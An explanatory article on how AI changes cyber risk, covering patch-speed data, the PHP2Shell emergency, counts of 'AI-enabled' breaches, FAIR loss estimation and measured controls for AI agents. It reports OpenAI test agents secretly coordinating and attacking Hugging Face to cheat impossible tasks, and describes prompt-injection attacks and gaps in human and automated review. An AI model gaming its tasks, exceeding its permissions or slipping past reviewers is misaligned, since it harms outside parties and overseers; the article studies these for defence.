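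The records behind the last row, which come from the security vendor Qualys, show the same pattern. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Qualys researcher Abbasi (2026) describes defenders as working harder and still falling behind. The records count every affected installation, so one flaw on 500 laptops counts 500 times. The total rose from 296 million to 527 million. Companies closed about 343 million within 28 days, up from about 216 million, but the number still open after 28 days more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million.

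None of this shows that AI caused the decline. Verizon mainly blames the volume of flaws, and although its press release emphasizes AI, it also notes that the data predate the latest frontier models. Attackers also didn't need to be fast. Nearly half of the listed flaws with detectable attacks were under attack almost every day, and four-fifths of those had been in the public catalogue since before 2024. AI may have contributed a little, since some of Anthropic's banned users were asking for help with software flaws during the same period, but the repair figures can't show how much.

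Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) links the repair figures to AI more strongly, but as a forecast. Tenable, which sells software for finding flaws and contributed data to Verizon's report, warns that AI could find flaws faster than companies can fix them. This could happen even if only defenders had the AI, because every flaw they report means another patch for companies to install.

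There is firmer evidence that regulators think organizations now have less time to fix flaws. In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix the highest-risk flaws within three days, and Sophos reports that the order cites AI as one reason. Sophos also reports that in 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, which controls mobile devices' access to company systems, within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration. They exploited another in LiteLLM, which connects companies' software to language models, within 36 hours of its disclosure. Although LiteLLM is AI software, it was the target of the attack, and Sophos doesn't show that the attackers used AI in either case.

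Suppose attackers used to need ten days to start exploiting a newly published flaw, and with AI they need one. A company that takes 43 days to fix it is exposed for 42 days instead of 33, an increase of about a quarter. A company that takes 12 days is exposed for 11 days instead of two. The faster company is still much safer, but it has lost most of the protection its speed used to give. The change would make little difference to the pump manufacturer, whose server had been missing a fix for four months.

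AI can speed up repairs too, but few companies use it for that. IBM reports that more than half of the organisations in its 2026 research used AI agents to detect and contain threats, while only 18% used them to manage flaws.

### Two emergencies after Verizon's data end

Verizon's data end in October 2025, and two events since then show what newer models can do. One involved a break-in, and the other mostly involved fear that one would happen.

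In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The attack began on 11 July, three days after the first message appeared on the agents' main message board on 8 July.

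These numbers are estimates. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

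That same month, Sophos wrote that fully autonomous intrusions remained unconfirmed at scale. The Hugging Face attack is a serious counterexample, because hundreds of agents took part and no person chose the target. But it happened at a leading AI developer with enormous computing power and with safety filters switched off. A criminal gang would struggle to reproduce those conditions today, though this may get easier as models become cheaper.

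The attack also counts differently for the two companies. For Hugging Face, the agents were outside attackers, and the weak point was whatever let them in. For OpenAI, the weak point was AI, because its own AI systems did damage that nobody had asked for.

The second event concerned PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had noticed the underlying bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help build working attacks and told PHP's maintainers. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) reports that details leaked on 20 October, before the fix was ready, and that the maintainers released an emergency update the next day. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide rush to install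 it.

OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*, The Next Web). The lead was short, as several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the update came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*).

However, an attempted attack isn't a breach. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but no breaches, and he thought the publicly available attack code didn't work. The headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* matches his account. The headline on Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes the attack as ravaging servers, which these other accounts don't support. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell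 postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

The lack of known breaches doesn't settle that question, because the emergency may have been exaggerated or the rush to install the update may have prevented the damage. Deniz describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours. A company that took Verizon's median of 43 days would have finished on 3 December. By then, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) had reported another flaw that reopened the same route. Companies can evidently act much faster than the median in an emergency, but they can't treat every flaw as an emergency.

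The PHP case also makes old decisions about patching less dependable. Companies and software makers put off some repairs because nobody knows how to exploit the flaw. If AI can find a way two years later, those decisions need periodic review. By the two-question test, AI was an amplifier in this case because it made existing bugs usable. If an attacker had stolen data this way, patching would have been the right control to blame.

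### Counting "AI-enabled" breaches

IBM reports that one in four malicious breaches in its 2026 study was "AI-enabled", a 56% increase on the year before, so the earlier share must have been about 16%. On its page for the study, IBM calls the 56% an increase in AI-driven attacks, but the share of breaches involving AI can rise even when the number of attacks doesn't.

The word "malicious" excludes breaches caused by mistakes and technical failures, which made up about half of all breaches in the 2025 edition. If the proportion was similar in 2026, about one in eight breaches was AI-enabled. Security Management omitted "malicious" and reported that attackers had used AI in one in four data breaches.

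It is also unclear how the companies knew that attackers had used AI. Most of the AI-enabled breaches involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. A finance clerk may learn that a video call was a deepfake when the real director denies having made it, but malware written with AI is much harder to recognise, as Sophos found. IBM's figure could be too low, because some companies will have missed the attacker's use of AI, or too high, because others may have assumed it when an email was unusually well written.

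Even a perfect count of AI-enabled breaches would show only that attackers used AI, not whether it made a difference. If every criminal used a chatbot to correct the grammar in phishing emails, every phishing breach would count as AI-enabled, although most, and possibly all, would have happened anyway.

IBM's cost comparison has a similar weakness because it compares AI-enabled breaches with all breaches, including those caused by employees' mistakes. Comparing them with other malicious breaches would show more about what AI adds to the cost.

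A breach in which the attacker used AI also doesn't show that the victim's AI was weak. If a deepfake of the pump manufacturer's director persuades the bookkeeper to transfer money, the weak point is a payment procedure that allows a transfer after a single call. The company could fix it by having the bookkeeper ring the director back on a known number, which would also stop a human impersonator.

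*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security vendor Safe Security, claimed that about 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. MIT Sloan withdrew it after security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that it labelled most major ransomware gangs as AI users without evidence. The paper counted every attack by a gang it classed as using AI, whether or not anyone had found AI in that attack. By that method, if five gangs carried out 80% of all attacks and each had used a chatbot once, all of their attacks would count as using AI.

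Investigators who look at individual cases find much less use of AI. Sophos cites the security firm GuidePoint, which described the use of AI by less mature gangs as rudimentary and thought fears of fully autonomous ransomware were overstated. PromptLock, which the security firm ESET announced in August 2025 as the first ransomware powered by AI, was most likely an academic prototype that no criminal had used.

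## Ranking AI against a company's other weak points

Whether or not attackers use AI, a security chief has to decide where next year's money goes. To do that, the chief has to rank the company's AI systems alongside its old servers and its staff logins, in this order:

1. List the company's AI systems, with the data each can read and the actions it can take.
2. For every weak point, AI or not, estimate how often it will cause a loss and what each loss will cost.
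3. Find the best available fix for each, and estimate its yearly cost and the share of the loss it would remove.
4. Rank the weak points by frequency, by expected yearly loss and by return on spending.
5. Change the estimates that are mostly guesses, and see whether the ranking changes.

Step 4 covers three of the four readings of "weakest link". The remaining one, the attacker's success rate, helps with the estimates in step 2.

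### Listing what each system can reach

Besides the name of each AI system, the company needs to know who can send it text, what it can read, what it can change or send, whose credentials it uses and who is responsible for it.

The company also needs to know which systems pass material to each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of several company agents can combine. Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, while another can read that folder and email outsiders. Together they can leak the records, which neither could do alone.

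In *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, Markovic (2026) describes how the bank Bradesco sorts its AI projects. The bank asks whether each project handles personal data, whether a person has to stay involved, and whether the work happens in real time or in batches. Each combination of answers has its own risk level and set of controls.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, interviewed 154 executives, some of whose organisations still used review processes designed for six-month projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. A list that relies on staff to report their own tools will then miss the unapproved ones. AWS sells AI services and benefits from faster approval, but slow reviews plausibly do give teams a reason to avoid them.

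### Estimating risk in money

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is an established method for the second step. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss." Frequency is how many times a year someone or something acts in a way that could cause harm, multiplied by the chance that harm follows. Magnitude is the direct cost of a loss plus any later cost from how customers, regulators and others react.

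Suppose a kitchen equipment wholesaler uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. Attackers send the assistant 10 malicious messages a year, and 2% of them cause a loss, which works out to 0.2 losses a year, or one every five years. Each loss costs $300,000 directly, and 40% of losses lead to a further $500,000 in lawsuits and lost customers, so the average loss is $500,000. The expected yearly loss is $100,000.

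An analyst doesn't have to estimate every part. If good records showed that such assistants cause one loss every five years, the analyst could start from 0.2 losses a year. FAIR also allows for uncertainty by using ranges instead of single numbers. A computer can then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which TechTarget describes as repeatedly drawing random values from those ranges. The result might be an estimated 50% chance of losing more than $100,000 in the next year.

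Where records are missing, people have to estimate the ranges. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine security experts gave a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then estimated again in a second round. One model of ransomware attacks needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The wholesaler, with five weak points and four quantities for each, would need 20.

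### Objections to the method

Detractors call FAIR's results guesswork, according to *Modelling cyber risk*, an article about banks' use of the model. A reader commenting on TaoSecurity's *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) had already warned that bad inputs produce bad results. SecurityScorecard's *Why the FAIR model can be so unfair* (2024) repeats the warning and adds that FAIR is slow and often needs a team of experts, but the company sells a competing way to assess security.

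FAIR Institute's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* replies that someone who rates a risk "high" or "medium" is also guessing, and shows less of their reasoning. This is a good reason to write guesses down, but doing so doesn't make them accurate. A board may also trust $312,400 more than "medium" even if the same person guessed both.

Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, warned that such models can give an "overly rosy view of risk", depending on their data. RiskLens, the company that created FAIR, replied in Security Boulevard's *Cyber Risk Quantification Too “Rosy”?* (2023). *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) objects that FAIR counts only what an analyst can express in money. If the wholesaler leaks a customer's home address to a stalker, FAIR counts the harm to the customer only to the extent that it costs the wholesaler money.

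The most serious practical objection is the lack of data. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) builds on FAIR but points out that FAIR gives no complete procedure for obtaining a company's own figures. *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues) attributes part of the shortage to companies' reluctance, until recently, to share incident and loss data they considered too sensitive. As a result, few could estimate their own exposure or compare themselves with others.

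Peters and Eian, who work for the security company Mnemonic, used 12 weeks of records from about 111,000 machines at 23 organisations to predict which machines would have a security incident the following week. Given one machine that had an incident and one that didn't, their model rated the first as riskier about 90% of the time. Its accuracy of more than 99.8% is less impressive, because only 0.134% of the weekly records involved an incident, so predicting "no incident" every time would have been right 99.87% of the time. The method replaces some guesses about how often incidents happen with data, but it doesn't estimate costs, and it wouldn't cover an AI agent that runs in a vendor's cloud rather than on one of the company's machines.

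### The wholesaler's five weak points

All the figures below are invented. Each incident counts under only one weak point, and the cost of each fix is a yearly cost.

| Weak point | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss | Cost of fix | Share of loss removed | Loss removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software | 0.10 | $5m | $500,000 | $400,000 | 50% | $0.63 |
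| Stolen credentials | 0.08 | $4m | $320,000 | $100,000 | 60% | $1.92 |
| Phishing | 0.10 | $3m | $300,000 | $150,000 | 30% | $0.60 |
| A supplier | 0.06 | $4m | $240,000 | $200,000 | 25% | $0.30 |
| AI assistant | 0.20 | $0.5m | $100,000 | $30,000 | 70% | $2.33 |

The assistant causes the most incidents but has the smallest expected loss, about 7% of the company's total. Fixing it also offers the best return, because the fix is cheap and removes most of that 7%.

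A fix can have the best return on its cost without producing the largest gain. After paying for the fix, the company would be $40,000 a year better off if it secured the assistant and $92,000 a year better off if it secured its logins. With $130,000 to spend, it should do both, but with only $100,000, it should secure the logins.

The other three fixes cost more than they save, but the company may still be able to reduce its largest expected loss by buying part of a fix. If patching only the servers that face the internet cost $100,000 and removed 40% of the loss from unpatched software, it would save $2 for every dollar spent, slightly more than securing the logins would.

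Suppose the wholesaler lets the assistant search the whole customer database and issue refunds, so that one event costs $5 million. The assistant's expected loss rises to $1 million, twice that of unpatched software, and each dollar spent on its fix prevents about $23 of expected loss. The assistant now ranks first by frequency, expected loss and return, although the model and the number of attacks are the same. If incidents are independent, the company's chance of at least one loss of $3 million or more in a year rises from about 29% to 42%. The fix may also become harder to adopt, because it would narrow the access the company has just granted.

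With the loss back at $500,000, the least certain figure is probably the frequency, because few companies have run such assistants for long.

| Assistant's events a year | Expected yearly loss | Rank by expected loss | Loss removed per dollar | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $10,000 | 5th | $0.23 | 5th |
| 0.10 | $50,000 | 5th | $1.17 | 2nd |
| 0.20 | $100,000 | 5th | $2.33 | 1st |
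| 0.50 | $250,000 | 4th | $5.83 | 1st |
| 1.00 | $500,000 | Joint 1st | $11.67 | 1st |

Fixing the assistant no longer ranks first for return if the assistant causes a loss less often than about once in six years. The original estimate was once in five years, and no company could tell those two rates apart from its own experience. The decision to buy the fix is easier, because the company wastes $23,000 a year at the lowest frequency and gains $320,000 a year at the highest.

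We can estimate rough odds for the ranking by assuming that the true frequency lies in this range and is equally likely to fall within any doubling, such as 0.02 to 0.04 or 0.2 to 0.4. There is then about an 81% chance that the assistant has the smallest expected loss, a 63% chance that its fix pays for itself and a 46% chance that the fix gives the best return. A full simulation would vary the other estimates as well.

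The share of loss a fix removes matters just as much. If the fix for the assistant removes less than about 58% of the loss instead of 70%, securing the logins is the better buy even at the original frequency.

### What controls achieve, and what they cost

For ordinary controls, there is some evidence from real companies. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies and found that reducing the attack surface was consistently the most effective measure, followed by fast patching. A second login step cut the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but it came last of 11 controls when the insurance broker Marsh compared whole organisations. One likely reason is that companies apply it unevenly, and an attacker needs only one account without it. The wholesaler therefore shouldn't enter 99% in its table.

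Comparisons between companies can also mislead. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* how simple statistics can link higher security spending with more break-ins. Companies that attract more attacks may spend more on defence, so an analysis has to account for the threat they face and how exposed they are.

Most of the measurements for AI agents come from laboratory attacks. The advice from the AWS interviews was to set an agent's limits outside the agent, since agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a system that does this by granting narrow permissions that soon expire. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money covers one payment and lasts 30 seconds. The system also refuses to pay a recipient whose name appears only in untrusted text.

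Suresh and Gao used 949 attacks from a benchmark called AgentDojo and 1,054 from another. With the system in place, attacks succeeded less often against both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded against GPT-5.4. The share of users' tasks that the agents finished while under attack changed by no more than about four percentage points. Suresh and Gao ran each test once and wrote the rules by hand for tools they already knew. An invoice agent with the same rules might refuse to pay any new supplier, because the supplier's bank details appear only on its invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of such controls should count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

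*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much security controls reduce an agent's usefulness. The team, mostly from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, compared its own control with 13 others. The table shows three of the controls on two benchmarks. DTap covers 14 kinds of work, and AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must adapt its plan. "Tasks done" is the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

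| Control | DTap: attacks that worked | DTap: tasks done | AgentDyn: attacks that worked | AgentDyn: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 31.1% | 77.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

Tool Filter limits which tools an agent can use. On AgentDyn it stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Progent checks each action against a policy. It reduced usefulness by only about five points on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Suresh and Gao used, but by more than 60 on AgentDyn. The small loss of usefulness that Suresh and Gao found may therefore not hold for open-ended work.

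The cost of a fix should include the work the assistant no longer completes. On DTap, Tool Filter cut successful attacks by 71%, close to the 70% assumed for the wholesaler, but it also cut completed tasks by 64%. If the assistant does $200,000 worth of work a year, losing 64% of it would cost $128,000, far more than the $70,000 the fix saves.

RATION kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness on DTap and cut successful attacks by 57%. If the wholesaler's loss fell by the same share, its fix would return $1.91 per dollar, nearly the same as securing the logins. But losses may fall less than successful attacks do, because attackers can try again and the attacks that still work may be the costly ones.

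Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from limits on what an agent can send and to whom. RATION takes these limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails. On AgentDyn, the limits alone cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1% and lowered the task completion rate by about three percentage points. In one part of DTap, they cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 14.7%. This fits the booking assistant, where restricting outgoing messages made the difference. However, an assistant that answers email on its own has no user request to take limits from, so the wholesaler would have to write them.

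Attackers who adapt can succeed more often than these figures suggest. In the same part of DTap, the full RATION system let through 6.4% of ordinary attacks but 15.7% of those that a search program had refined against it. Most of the successful attacks changed the descriptions of the agent's tools, and protecting those descriptions reduced the figure to 1.2%.

A sandbox also limits what leaves the company, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

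Human approval can be the weakest control on irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding tool. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't show carelessness. In the accompanying test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands.

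In Anthropic's own test, its automatic reviewer caught 89% of the same commands. In an outside test of 128 ambiguous cases, the reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

Some human failures come from the way companies ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and human review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests a day may protect a company better than one who gets five hundred and has stopped reading them.

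The timing of a request matters too. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut the time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This suggests that well-placed checks needn't slow people down, though the main results cover time and preference, not security. The wholesaler might ask the clerk to approve only large refunds and bulk exports, and show the amount and recipient in plain words.

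Human approval also takes staff time. Nagaraja and Bahsi give it the highest of their four cost levels and give limits on users' roles the second lowest. In their model of prompt injection, human approval added nothing to the score once other controls had made it hard enough for an attacker to reach the model. They still consider it useful as a last check on dangerous medical actions.

There is much less evidence on replacing shadow AI with an approved tool. Akamai's data showed that staff use company accounts for products the company supplies, but not how many leaks this prevents. An approved tool gives the company more control, but it could encourage staff to paste in more. The wholesaler could measure the effect by counting attempts to send confidential data to any AI tool, approved or not, before and after the change.

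### Errors in a report to the board

The wholesaler's board might receive a slide with three claims: AI incidents quadrupled last year, attackers broke into 90% of AI agents in tests, and the company should buy a $250,000-a-year platform to protect its assistant.

The slide makes no comparison. It leaves out how many incidents began with passwords, old software or suppliers, and what they cost.

The "quadrupled" figure also has no denominator. It might mean a rise from one incident to four. If the number of employees using AI grew from 50 to 250 in the same year, incidents per user fell by a fifth. To interpret the 90% figure, readers need the number of agents tested, the number of attempts on each and a definition of success.

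AI may play a different role in each of the four incidents. Suppose a salesperson pasted a price list into a chatbot, a criminal cloned a director's voice, someone logged in to an AI vendor's website with a stolen password, and the assistant followed an instruction hidden in an email. The platform would address only the last.

Finally, the 90% may come from the company that sells the platform. It could still be accurate, but the board should ask for results from the wholesaler's own assistant, with and without the platform, including how much ordinary work the assistant still completes. A vendor can also have an interest in the method of calculation. An employee of Safe Security, the vendor involved in the withdrawn MIT paper on ransomware, wrote the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, and Safe Security is the institute's technical adviser.

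The board can check whether the platform is worth its price without asking the vendor. With the assistant's original access, the expected loss from attacks on it is $100,000 a year, so a $250,000 platform couldn't pay for itself even if it stopped them all. With the wider access, the platform would pay for itself by preventing a quarter of the expected loss, but the company could also avoid most of the loss by removing the extra access.
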